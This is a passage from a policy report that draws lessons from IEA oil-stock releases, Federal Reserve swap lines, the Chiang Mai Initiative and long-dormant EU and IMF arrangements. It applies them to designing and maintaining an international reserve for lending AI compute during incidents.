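The Iranian revolution tested the sharing system less than five years later. The world lost up to 5.6 million barrels a day of Iranian oil between November 1978 and April 1979, and prices more than doubled by 1980. A British minister told parliament that two members had temporary shortfalls of over 7 percent but managed without the sharing system (Hansard, 1982). The IEA's own history, written in the 1990s, confirms that members had still never activated it, and the agency's current list of collective actions contains only joint releases of stocks.

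One reason is that the trigger measures barrels, while much of the damage in 1979 came from the price. Other producers replaced part of the Iranian oil, but companies and governments feared running out and bought more than they needed. The group as a whole could stay below a 7 percent loss while its members paid twice as much for oil.

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System*, the deeper fault in the rule for a single country is that it will seldom apply. In a working market, a country that loses one supplier outbids other buyers for another supplier's oil, which spreads the shortage to everyone as a higher price instead of leaving that one country short.

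Members may also have been unwilling to share. *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990), an Oil & Gas Journal editorial written two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, called the 7 percent trigger arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if asked to share. This was a guess, and nobody tested it. But sharing would have been awkward for a government, which would have had to tell its own drivers that a tanker was going to another country.

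The founders did deal with one problem that an AI arrangement would share: private companies controlled most of what governments needed. In 1973 only the oil companies knew where the oil was, and they owned much of the oil and the ships. The IEA set up a board of company advisers in 1975. It also arranged for company supply experts to work in Paris during an emergency, staying on their employers' payroll but answering only to the agency. By the mid-1990s, about 40 companies covering an estimated 70 percent of international supply were reporting data.

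The oil companies would not take part without protection from competition law. Congress gave them a defence against antitrust claims in 1975, but only for a few years at a time, and it nearly expired during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 before Congress renewed it. An antitrust exemption for AI companies that pool chips would need to last longer, or at least be unable to expire during an emergency.

The agency could also collect emergency data without starting to share oil. When it did, companies and governments reported production, trade and stocks for the previous two months, the current month and the next two. The IEA activated this system in 1979 and again within about a week of the invasion of Kuwait, and judged that it worked well. A compute arrangement could copy this by having members report how many chips they could recall, now and in the coming weeks, before anyone decided whether to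 recall them.

### Six joint releases

In 1984 the members agreed on a looser method for disruptions of any size. The staff assess how much oil the market has lost and how much producers can add, then advise the governing board, which can reach a decision within a day or two. Each member's share is roughly proportional to its oil consumption. Members put the oil on the market for anyone to buy, rather than sending it to a particular country.

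They have done this six times.

| Decision | Cause | Volume | Time since the disruption began |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day, including some savings in consumption | Over five months |
| 2 September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | 4 days |
| 23 June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels | About four months |
| 1 March 2022 | Russian invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | 5 days |
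| 1 April 2022 | The same war | 120 million barrels | 36 days |
| 11 March 2026 | War with Iran and closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels | 11 days |

The delays vary because the board uses its judgement, and its members can disagree about what counts as a shortage. In autumn 1990 the IEA said there was no physical shortage, even though Iraq and Kuwait had stopped exporting. Oil & Gas Journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* replied that the market was balanced only because fear and high prices had cut consumption by 1.2 million barrels a day. The board agreed on a plan on 11 January 1991 and activated it on 17 January, as the air war began. Oil prices fell by about a third that day, but traders had seen that the first attacks had gone well, so it is hard to tell how much the release contributed.

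The Strait of Hormuz crisis has been by far the largest test. A war that began on 28 February 2026 soon stopped most traffic through the strait, which normally carries 20 million barrels of oil a day. The IEA called an extraordinary meeting on 10 March, and all 32 members agreed the next day to release a record 400 million barrels from their oil stocks (IEA, 2026). The United States promised 172 million and Japan 80 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026).

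Japan depends heavily on oil from the Gulf. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said it would start releasing stocks as early as 16 March without waiting for formal IEA approval, according to AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions*. IEA members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March.

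The rest took much longer. By 6 November, almost eight months after the decision, members had released 349 million barrels. They planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, bringing the total to about 420 million, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). Part of the delay came from the decision's wording, which let each member release oil on a timetable that suited its national circumstances. Twelve European countries did not set a joint deadline for releasing 42.6 million barrels until late October. By then, Donald Trump had threatened to ban exports of American diesel, according to Gulf News' *European nations to release 42.6m barrels of oil* (2026).

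The release averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day over those eight months, which is small compared with the 20 million that normally passed through the strait. Oil cost around $70 a barrel before the war and nearly $120 at its peak. The price had already fallen to about $90 before the announcement and was just under $90 afterwards, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026). The IEA credits other routes, other suppliers and flexible refineries, as well as stocks, with cushioning the shock. Vaitheeswaran (2026) argues in *Crude Calculations* that the main cushion was the world's ability to use less oil. The release nevertheless helped by adding oil when little else could, and members still held about 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks in October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026).

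Governments use the joint release, even though it needed everyone's consent in 2026, instead of the method that starts automatically, because the joint release requires much less of them. No government has to decide which country deserves its oil, each can choose its own pace, and its voters benefit from the same lower price as everybody else.

### Dollars from the Federal Reserve

Banks outside the United States borrow and lend huge amounts in dollars, but their own central banks cannot create dollars when lenders panic. A swap line lets those central banks get dollars from the Federal Reserve (the Fed). For example, the European Central Bank (ECB) gives the Fed euros and receives dollars at the day's exchange rate. It then auctions the dollars to European banks, which put up collateral. After a period of one week to three months, the ECB returns the dollars with interest and gets its euros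 back at the original rate. The Fed doesn't have to assess whether a French or German bank can repay, because the ECB owes it the dollars even if that bank fails.

The Fed announced swap lines of $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank on 12 December 2007. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Fed enlarged the lines and added others, until 14 central banks had one. It also removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Lending through the lines peaked at over $580 billion in December 2008.

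By early 2010 borrowing through the Fed's swap lines had fallen to almost nothing, and the Fed let them expire on 1 February. Greece's debt crisis then frightened lenders to European banks. On 9 May the Fed reopened the lines with the European Central Bank and the central banks of Britain, Canada and Switzerland, and a day later with the Bank of Japan. In October 2013 the Fed and these five central banks made the lines permanent.

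When the COVID-19 panic hit in March 2020, the Fed made borrowing through the permanent lines cheaper and offered loans for longer periods. Four days later it opened temporary lines for nine more central banks, all of which also had temporary lines in 2008. Lending reached about $449 billion in late May. The temporary lines closed at the end of 2021.

These repeated openings make it possible to compare how long the first loan took.

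| Line | Announced | First dollar auction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, new | 12 December 2007 | 17 December 2007 | 5 |
| South Korea, new | 29 October 2008 | 2 December 2008 | 34 |
| ECB, reopened | 9 May 2010 | 11 May 2010 | 2 |
| ECB, permanent line on better terms | 15 March 2020 | 18 March 2020 | 3 |
| South Korea, reopened | 19 March 2020 | 31 March 2020 | 12 |

Both central banks were faster the second time, when they had old contracts to copy and staff who had done it before. Urgency also explains some of the difference. In 2008 South Korea still had over $200 billion in reserves, and the won rose by about 14 percent on the day after the announcement, so its central bank could take its time. Four of the 14 central banks never borrowed in that crisis, but they benefited because everyone knew they could.

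The Fed had a selfish reason to lend. Foreign banks that could not borrow dollars would have sold American assets or bid up the cost of borrowing in New York, harming the American economy. For the same reason, the Fed left out countries whose troubles mattered less to the United States. When Fed officials discussed new lines in October 2008, they looked for large, well-run economies with close financial ties to America. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea got lines of $30 billion each. Iceland, whose banks had just collapsed, asked for a line and did not get one. Indonesia also asked without success, as did Turkey in 2020.

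In March 2020 the Fed began letting foreign central banks temporarily exchange US government bonds for dollars. Holding the bonds removed most of the Fed's risk, so it could be less selective about which central banks it dealt with. But a country had to own the bonds already, and the poorest countries own few.

### The Chiang Mai Initiative

In 1997 investors pulled their money out of Thailand, then Indonesia and South Korea. All three governments had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and usually requires changes in economic policy in return. Japan proposed a separate Asian fund that year, but the United States opposed it. In May 2000 finance ministers from China, Japan, South Korea and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations met in the Thai city of Chiang Mai and agreed on a more modest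 plan, a network of swap agreements between pairs of countries.

The members replaced the network with a single $120 billion agreement in March 2010 and doubled it to $240 billion in 2014. Each central bank keeps its own reserves rather than paying them into a common fund, and promises to lend them if a member asks and the others approve by a two-thirds majority.

The main restriction is the link to the IMF. At first a member could borrow only 10 percent of its maximum unless it also had an IMF programme. The members raised this limit to 20 percent in 2005, 30 percent in 2014 and 40 percent in 2021. Indonesia, for example, can borrow up to about $22.8 billion, but only $9.1 billion without an IMF programme. The likely lenders, above all Japan and China, wanted this link because they did not trust themselves to tell a neighbour to cut its budget. Until 2011 they also had no joint office to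 study members' economies.

South Korea needed dollars badly in autumn 2008, when foreign lenders were refusing to renew loans to its banks. It had the Chiang Mai agreements, which it and its neighbours had set up to lend to each other in a crisis, but four-fifths of that money depended on an IMF programme. The rest probably came to a few billion dollars, which it would have had to request from several governments in turn. The Fed's line was worth $30 billion and had no policy conditions. In December South Korea also arranged much larger swaps with China and Japan, outside the Chiang Mai agreements and without the IMF link.

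After the Fed refused it a swap line, Indonesia arranged $5.5 billion of standby loans from the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, Japan and Australia. By 2025 no member had borrowed from the Chiang Mai Initiative. Some supporters argue that it reassures investors simply by existing, as the Fed's unused lines did in 2008. That is possible, but only if investors believe a member could get the money, and in 2008 South Korea evidently did not think it worth asking.

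### Why borrowers stay away

Stigma, the fear that asking for help will make a borrower look weak, was especially strong in South Korea, where people still call the events of 1997 "the IMF crisis". On 29 October 2008, the day the Fed announced its credit line for South Korea, the IMF announced a new short-term loan for well-run countries, without its usual policy conditions. South Korea was an obvious candidate but took the Fed's money instead, and no country used the IMF loan before the IMF abolished it the next year. The terms of the two offers were not identical, but policy conditions alone cannot explain South Korea's choice.

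Banks behave in the same way. American banks can borrow directly from the Fed through its discount window, but many avoided it during the financial crisis because they feared rivals would find out and conclude they were in trouble. In December 2007 the Fed began to auction loans as well, against the same collateral. Many banks bid at the same time and the money arrived days later, so taking part did not suggest that a bank was about to fail. At one auction in September 2008, banks paid 3.75 percent for loans while the discount window charged 2.25 percent.

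Stigma around borrowing can sustain itself. Suppose ten countries belong to a compute reserve, and one has suffered a breach so serious that it would lose 100 units of public and investor confidence if outsiders were certain of it. Borrowing chips is worth 30 units to each of the others. If all ten borrow regularly, outsiders see a 1 in 10 chance that any one borrower is the country in trouble, so each borrower loses 10 units of confidence, which is less than the benefit. If only the country in trouble and one other borrow, the chance is 1 in 2 and each loses 50. The other country will then stop borrowing, and the country in trouble will lose the full 100 if it asks. It will delay its request until help is worth more than that, by which time the damage may be well advanced.

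A hospital network that asks for help during an AI incident risks its reputation and also reveals to attackers that its defences are down. Keeping requests confidential would reduce both risks. The lender could also act before anyone asks, as the Fed did with its auctions, by offering every member some computing time as soon as a flaw in widely used software became known.

### What carries over to compute

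| Facility | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil sharing | Loss of 7 percent of consumption | IEA staff make the finding; the board can block it | Up to 23 days on paper | Never | Members must hold stocks and cut consumption |
| IEA joint release | Judgement that a disruption is serious | Member governments | 4 days to over five months to decide; some deliveries took most of a year | Six times | Each member sets its own timetable |
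| Fed's permanent swap lines | A shortage of dollars | The Fed and the borrowing central bank | 3 days in March 2020 | Often | Repayment with interest; five central banks only |
| Fed's temporary swap lines | A worldwide panic | The Fed | 12 and 34 days for South Korea | 2007–10 and 2020–21 | Selection by the Fed |
| Chiang Mai Initiative | A member's request | Two-thirds of members' votes | Unknown | None by 2025 | IMF programme for more than 40 percent |

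The six oil releases are less encouraging for compute than they might seem, because they worked without anyone choosing who should get the oil. Adding a few thousand chips to the rental market would lower the price slightly for every customer, but it would not help country B's hospitals, which need a particular model, permission to use it and a secure place for their records. A compute reserve has to send help to a named recipient, and members never used the part of the 1974 system designed to do that with oil.

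The market objection to oil sharing, that a country short of oil can usually outbid another buyer, is weaker for chips. A country cannot pay a developer to unlock a restricted model overnight or pay Washington for an export licence, so isolated shortages do happen in AI. A reserve should therefore concentrate on access that money cannot buy quickly, and a rich country that needs only ordinary chips should probably rent them.

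The more useful part of the oil treaty may be its requirement that every member have a plan ready for using less oil, though members may draw on spare stocks instead of making the cuts. A compute reserve has no stocks to draw on, so it would consist almost entirely of such plans, with each owner listing in advance the training jobs it would stop first. The treaty's automatic start is also worth copying, at least for small requests, so that an owner who objected would have to win a vote to stop the loan.

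A compute arrangement can copy the signed contract and the division of risk from the swap lines. A national AI institute could borrow chips from a foreign company and lend them to its own hospitals, as the ECB does with dollars. The company would then deal with one borrower it knew, and the institute would answer for any misuse. The Fed's choice of partners is a more worrying precedent. An American developer has a strong interest in helping a country whose hacked hospitals could spread the attack to the developer's customers, and a weaker one in helping a small, poorly connected state. Such a state would need a written right to receive help, because it could not count on the lender's self-interest.

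The Chiang Mai Initiative shows the risk of making loans depend on a second institution's approval. A compute-sharing agreement might similarly require an AI safety institute to inspect a borrower's systems before the borrower can receive more than, say, 40 percent of its share. If the inspection were slow or embarrassing, borrowers would look elsewhere, as South Korea did. Owners of compute need some protection, but they could get much of it by inspecting members every year rather than after a request.

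All three comparisons fail on cost. Oil keeps for decades in an underground salt cavern, but at OpenAI's reported cost per chip, keeping 25,000 chips idle for emergencies would cost about $650 million a year, and within a few years newer chips would do the same work for much less. That rules out a stockpile of any size. Lending chips does have one advantage over releasing oil, because the owner gets them back and has nothing to refill.

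Dollars also differ from chips because the Fed can create as many as it likes. In October 2008 it could credibly promise four central banks unlimited dollars, but no owner of chips could make a similar promise. If one flaw let AI agents into hospital networks in ten countries on the same night, every member would want its share of the reserve at once, and the owners would want their own chips back to search their own networks. The parties would need a rule for rationing chips, as the 1974 treaty, despite its faults, had for oil.

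## How can an arrangement stay usable through years without use?

By 2025 the Chiang Mai Initiative had gone 25 years without making a loan. The parties to an AI arrangement would probably have small incidents every year, but they could wait much longer for one that required thousands of borrowed chips. Until then, their staff would have to keep contacts, permissions and definitions up to date for an event that might not happen until after they had all left their jobs.

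### How dormancy does damage

Contacts go out of date quickly. When the international network of AI institutes began in November 2024, its members included the British and American AI Safety Institutes. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed and refocused its own in June. The original list would have had two wrong names within seven months. The US-China channel depends even more on individuals, since Scott Bessent and He Lifeng lead it. Those leaders could change when China holds its next party congress in 2027 or when the United States gets a new president in January 2029.

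A facility that nobody has used is vulnerable to budget cuts because it looks like an easy saving. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and medical stockpiles for a pandemic or earthquake. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying the roughly $5.8 million a year needed to maintain them, and it no longer had the hospitals when COVID-19 arrived.

Uncertainty about who may act can be just as harmful. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to correct it. The agency had no procedure for withdrawing an alert, and staff called the federal emergency agency to check whether they were allowed to send a correction, although they didn't need permission.

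Definitions and members' interests also change during a long quiet period. Two European cases show how much this matters compared with simple neglect.

### A law that waited twenty years

The European Union adopted the Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after wars in the former Yugoslavia drove large numbers of people into its member states. Once governments activate it, people fleeing a particular country get residence permits and access to work, schooling and medical care, without each having to go through an asylum case first.

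Only the European Commission can propose activation. A member state may ask it for a proposal but can't force a vote. The Council of national ministers then decides by qualified majority, which now means at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Activation requires a "mass influx" of displaced people, but the directive gives no number for it.

Italy and Malta asked for activation in 2011, when people were arriving from North Africa, but the Commission made no proposal. It made none in 2015 either, when more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean. Governments were already arguing over who should take them in. In September 2015 ministers voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Many governments also feared that a promise of group protection would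 attract more people.

In September 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the directive and replacing it with a new form of protection. Lawmakers were still debating this when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activating the directive on 2 March, and ministers unanimously adopted the proposal on 4 March, eight days after the invasion. By 2025 more than 4 million people had protection under the directive.

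The voting rule was the same in 2015 and 2022, so it can't explain the difference. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa and choose where to go. Governments also agreed not to send them back to the first country they had reached, so nobody had to vote on a quota. Hungary, Romania and Slovakia, which had opposed relocation in 2015, all border Ukraine and wanted people to be able to travel onward. Sympathy for a neighbour under attack also helped.

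The directive was ready because member states had written it into their national laws long before and because it had no expiry date. Its practical side was less ready, and the Commission took until 31 May, almost three months after activation, to open a shared system for spotting people who had registered in two countries. The directive also appeared to limit protection to three years, and governments have had to rely on a disputed reading of the text to extend that protection to March 2027.

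### Two credit lines at the IMF

The IMF lends mainly from quotas, the money its members pay in. It set up the General Arrangements to Borrow in 1962 so that 11 rich countries, or their central banks, would lend it more if quotas ran short. According to the IMF's *General Arrangements to Borrow* (2017), the IMF used them in July 1998, for the first time in 20 years, to help finance a loan to Russia.

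By then the IMF was already preparing a replacement with more lenders. According to the IMF's *The New Arrangements to Borrow*, 26 countries and monetary authorities promised up to 34 billion SDR under the new scheme, which took effect in November 1998. (The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.40 in 2017.) From then on the IMF could use the old arrangements only if the new lenders had rejected a request, and the old arrangements no longer increased the total it could borrow.

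The old arrangements had also stayed at 17 billion SDR since 1983. By 2017 that was less than 3 percent of the 658 billion SDR available from quotas and the newer lenders. The participants unanimously agreed to let the old arrangements lapse on 25 December 2018, and the IMF (2017) cited their long disuse, small size and less flexible terms. The closure was orderly because the lenders had moved the function elsewhere.

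The New Arrangements have gone unused for over ten years. The IMF's *Renewal of and Modifications to the New Arrangements to Borrow* (2024) gives 25 February 2016 as the end of their last activation. Before the IMF can use them again, its managing director must propose an activation period of up to six months, normally only when the IMF's capacity to lend from quotas is about to fall below 100 billion SDR. Unless the lenders all agree, the proposal needs the support of those providing 85 percent of the credit, and then the approval of the IMF's Executive Board. The United States and Japan each provide more than 15 percent, so either can block it. A lender whose finances are too weak to contribute has no vote.

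| Arrangement | Who proposes activation | Vote required | Periods without use | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary Protection Directive | European Commission | Qualified majority of member states | July 2001 to March 2022 | None |
| General Arrangements to Borrow | IMF managing director | Two-thirds of lenders, with three-fifths of the credit, then the Executive Board | About 20 years before July 1998, then until 2018 | Lapsed December 2018 |
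| New Arrangements to Borrow | IMF managing director | 85 percent of the credit, then the Executive Board | Since February 2016 | 31 December 2030, unless renewed |

The IMF must decide whether to renew the New Arrangements to Borrow at least 12 months before each term ends, after reviewing how activation has worked. In July 2024 it renewed them until the end of 2030, according to the Australian Government's *Renewal of and Modification to the New Arrangements to Borrow* (2025). The deadline forces officials to reread the text every few years, and the year's notice gives them time to find an alternative if they decide to close the arrangement.

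However, an expiry date could have ended the Temporary Protection Directive. With five-year terms, it would have come up for renewal in 2016, just after the quarrel over relocation, and in 2021, when the Commission wanted to repeal it. Governments might well have let it lapse a year before they needed it. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring a review on a fixed date but staying in force unless its members vote to end it.

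### What research says about inactive organisations

International organisations often outlive their usefulness. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations meant to promote trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as their wealth and distance apart. A "zombie" still operated, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organisation was missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* or listed there as inactive.

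Gray tracked the condition of modern trade bodies from year to year and found that about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. *Death of international organizations* finds a much higher death rate, with more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 now gone, but that figure adds up deaths over two centuries and covers every kind of organisation.

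Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees there. Hardship pay is a rough proxy for staff quality, and the results are correlations, though they held after she allowed for members' wealth and conflicts. One of her examples is CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation based in Guyana. A 2012 review found that many of its committed senior staff were past retirement age and that few younger people were ready to succeed them.

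Gray's measures would be misleading for an emergency facility, which may be quiet because there has been no emergency. She acknowledges that some organisations, mostly in security, are meant to lie dormant until needed. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later policy brief, adds that dormancy can be politically useful, because a minimal operation cheaply preserves legal authority, institutional memory and a way to coordinate. For example, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation lost its main purpose in the 1950s when American reconstruction aid ended, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961.

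That example supports keeping people in contact more than it supports signing an agreement and setting it aside. Gray's brief also distinguishes a lack of political demand from a lack of administrative capacity, which helps clarify what maintenance can achieve. In 2015 European governments did not want to use the directive, and training would not have changed that. In 2022 they wanted to use it but had no shared registration system, which officials could have built beforehand.

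### What exercises uncover

The IAEA rehearses the two nuclear conventions at three levels. The simplest exercises check that contact points receive a message and answer it. The next level tests particular tasks, such as filling in a report or arranging assistance. Every few years the agency runs a full exercise lasting a day or more. In the most recent, in June 2025, more than 75 countries responded to a simulated accident at a Romanian nuclear plant. The agency can run the simpler tests often because they don't depend on organising a full exercise.

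Exercises are a good way to find confusion about roles. From January to August 2019, American officials practised for an influenza pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. They found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that states didn't know where to send requests for equipment. The 2024 rehearsal of America's computing reserve showed that participants disagreed about what the reserve was for.

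Chiang Mai members have held regular test runs too, some with the IMF, whose involvement they need for the largest loans. The tests helped them revise their operating guidelines and, in 2020, bring their rules on loan length closer to the IMF's. Otherwise, a country would have discovered the mismatch when it asked for a loan during a crisis.

Faults found in an exercise can still go unfixed. Britain's Exercise Cygnus found in 2016 that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully carried out only 8 of the exercise's 22 detailed recommendations. An exercise report therefore needs to name a person to fix each fault and set a deadline, and someone outside the exercise team needs to check that the fixes are made.

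Exercises are also little evidence of whether members will act when they have to give something up. The IEA tested its 1974 oil-sharing rules repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, but its members never used them. The agency now runs emergency exercises roughly every two years and reviews each member's plans about every five. This practice may have helped the members agree within a day in March 2026, but they were using the looser method they already preferred.

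### Contact tests and small uses

The UN sends a test message every six months to the contacts in its directory for cyber incidents and asks them to acknowledge it. Without such tests, a contact list can go out of date unnoticed. Suppose seven parties each name one contact, who has a 20 percent chance each year of changing jobs or losing the relevant duties. After five years without a test, the chance that any given contact is still valid is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, and the chance that all seven are is about 0.04 percent.

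If the parties test every three months and replace anyone who has left, each contact has about a 95 percent chance of working just before the next test. The chance that all seven work is then about 68 percent. Giving every contact a deputy raises this to about 98 percent, as long as the two don't leave together. The deputy should come from a different team, because a single reorganisation could otherwise remove both.

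The way to find out whether a facility works is to use it, since a reply to a test message shows only that someone is there. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that failed in March 2023, had access to the Federal Reserve's discount window but had not tested it in 2022. When customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, the bank could not move enough collateral into place in time to borrow what it needed. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve criticised this lack of preparation, although the bank might have failed anyway because of its losses.

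Central banks with permanent swap lines make small trial transactions to check that the lines still work. For AI, an institute could borrow 40 chips for a day and run a defensive model on invented hospital records. Staff would learn whether their passwords work, whether the software runs and whether the lender's lawyers object. Frequent small messages, like the launch notices between Washington and Moscow, test a warning channel in the same way.

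### Annexes and deputies

Negotiators can put the parts of a treaty that will become outdated fastest into an annex with an easier amendment procedure. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already listed by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which is partly why the Kigali Amendment took so long.

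Even a simplified procedure may be too slow for AI. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. But the convention already banned using Novichok as a weapon, because it bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, whether or not it is listed. The list only determined what members had to declare and let inspectors see.

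Reducing a lender's commitment under the New Arrangements to Borrow is hard because it requires that lender's consent as well as an 85 percent majority. The IMF's board approved a reduction in January 2024 as part of a larger change in its funding and gave lenders until that November to agree. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline again, to 15 November 2026. An AI agreement should probably give the same protection to the number of chips each owner has promised, since few owners would sign if others could raise it. It shouldn't make a list of software tests as hard to change.

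Good drafting can also avoid the need for amendments. An earlier version of the New Arrangements required reviewers to consider the effect of the "Sixteenth Review" of quotas. That wording became outdated once the review ended. In 2024 IMF staff proposed referring to any change in quotas instead.

The agreement could name an office rather than a person to activate it, and list two deputies in order. If the first official doesn't answer within an hour, the next one gains the authority to act. That would have helped in Hawaii, where staff could reach people but didn't know who had to approve the message. The deputies need written authority in advance, because a junior official is unlikely to take charge without it during an emergency.

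### Why AI shortens the life of a text

A treaty's definition of a nuclear accident can last for decades because reactors change slowly, but AI changes so quickly that a definition of dangerous AI may be out of date before the treaty comes into force. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It took about twice as long to add Novichok to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals.

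The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. Suppose a 2025 agreement had required developers to notify one another when a model passed 50 percent on Tier 4. By late 2026, every leading developer might be sending notices about every new model, and the parties could still disagree about which version of the test counted.

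Thresholds based on training compute become outdated as developers find ways to get the same results with less computation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's law uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^25 operations would need only about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, well below the EU threshold.

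Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass the same threshold. Both laws therefore allow for their figures becoming outdated. The European Commission can change its number without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend any updates to its law's definitions every year.

An effect-based definition describes what an AI system has done, such as entering a hospital's network without permission, so it stays usable regardless of how capable the system is or how its developer trained it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to the EU's rules for digital failures in finance. Those rules use measures that don't depend on a particular technology, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two member states.

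Criteria based on effects are still incomplete. Gomez and colleagues point out that their severity scale scores each kind of harm separately, so the Grok images, which reached level 3 in several categories, scored no higher than an incident that reached it in one. Once most software contains some AI, requiring that AI contributed to an incident will exclude almost nothing. The parties would then need to tighten the other requirements to avoid a flood of reports about ordinary faults.

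| Definition by | Example | How it ages | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | An AI agent enters someone else's network without permission | Slowly, though AI involvement becomes less distinctive | Warnings to victims and requests for help |
| Capability | A model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own | In months if tied to one benchmark, more slowly if described in words | Alerts before anyone is harmed |
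| Training compute | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Within a year or two, as methods improve and more models qualify | Deciding which developers must name contacts |

The main text of a mutual-aid agreement should define incidents by their effects, because the hospital in country B can see that its booking system is offline but not how much compute went into the agent responsible. A short list of dangerous capabilities, similar to the "red lines" that Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree on beforehand, could cover threats that have not yet caused harm. An annex would list the tests that currently count as evidence of each capability. If a test became useless, the duty to warn would remain while experts chose a replacement.

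### A maintenance calendar

The following calendar is for a hypothetical agreement between four countries and three AI developers, each with a contact and two deputies.

| When | Task | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Each party sends a short report on a minor intrusion, software flaw or near miss, or confirms that it has none | All seven reports arrive on time |
| January, April, July and October | An unannounced contact test, twice a year at night or on a weekend | The contact or a deputy replies within an hour |
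| February | Experts revise the annex of tests and the compute threshold | Changes take effect after 30 days unless three parties object |
| May | An institute borrows 40 chips and runs a defensive model on invented records | Work starts within 24 hours of the request |
| June | Lawyers renew user approvals, export licences and privacy permissions | Each remains valid for at least 18 months |
| September | A half-day discussion exercise, replaced every third year by a full 24-hour one | Participants agree within 15 minutes who may activate the agreement |
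| November | The parties approve the budget and publish a list of faults, each with a person responsible and a deadline | No fault stays open for more than a year |
| Every third November | A review of the whole text | The agreement continues unless five of the seven parties vote to end or replace it |

Each party would spend about 30 working days on this in an ordinary year: 6 on the monthly reports, 1 on the contact tests, 5 on the annex, 3 on the chip drill, 4 on the permissions, 8 on the exercise and 3 on the November meeting. Together, the seven parties would spend 210 days, or roughly one full-time job. This total excludes the duty officers, who could work in existing 24-hour cyber centres, and the larger exercise every third year. The chips for the drill would cost $2,840 at the $71 per chip per day that OpenAI's reported costs imply.

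Suppose that in April one developer's contact has left the company and the first deputy replies after 50 minutes. The developer passes but has five working days to name a replacement. In May the institute finds that its account has expired and takes 30 hours to start work, so the delay goes on the November list. The September exercise opens with a hospital outage that might involve AI, because the parties will need the most practice with such cases.

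A real incident can replace an exercise if the parties record what went wrong. If a party misses two contact tests in a row, the others write to its minister or chief executive, whose own office has to answer the next test.

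## Would the parties keep their promises in a crisis?

A well-rehearsed arrangement can still fail if the owner of the chips decides to keep them. Once country B's hospitals are offline, the owner in country A no longer expects to gain from its promise and can only lose by helping. *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (2026) points out that Borch's theorem, a classic result that a group does best by pooling its members' separate risks, assumes that everyone will honour the agreement.

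Villages without courts or insurers face the same problem. *Solidarity Networks in Preindustrial Societies* (Fafchamps, 1992) considers farmers who promise before the season to pool their crops. After the harvest, a farmer with a good crop does better by keeping it, so a promise for a single season can't be relied on. But if the farmers expect to need each other for years, anyone who refuses to share can expect worse treatment later, so sharing may be in everybody's interest.

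### A promise between two parties

*Reciprocity Without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) works out the best arrangement that two self-interested households could sustain in this way. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) uses a simpler model in which people do each other favours, which is closer to lending chips.

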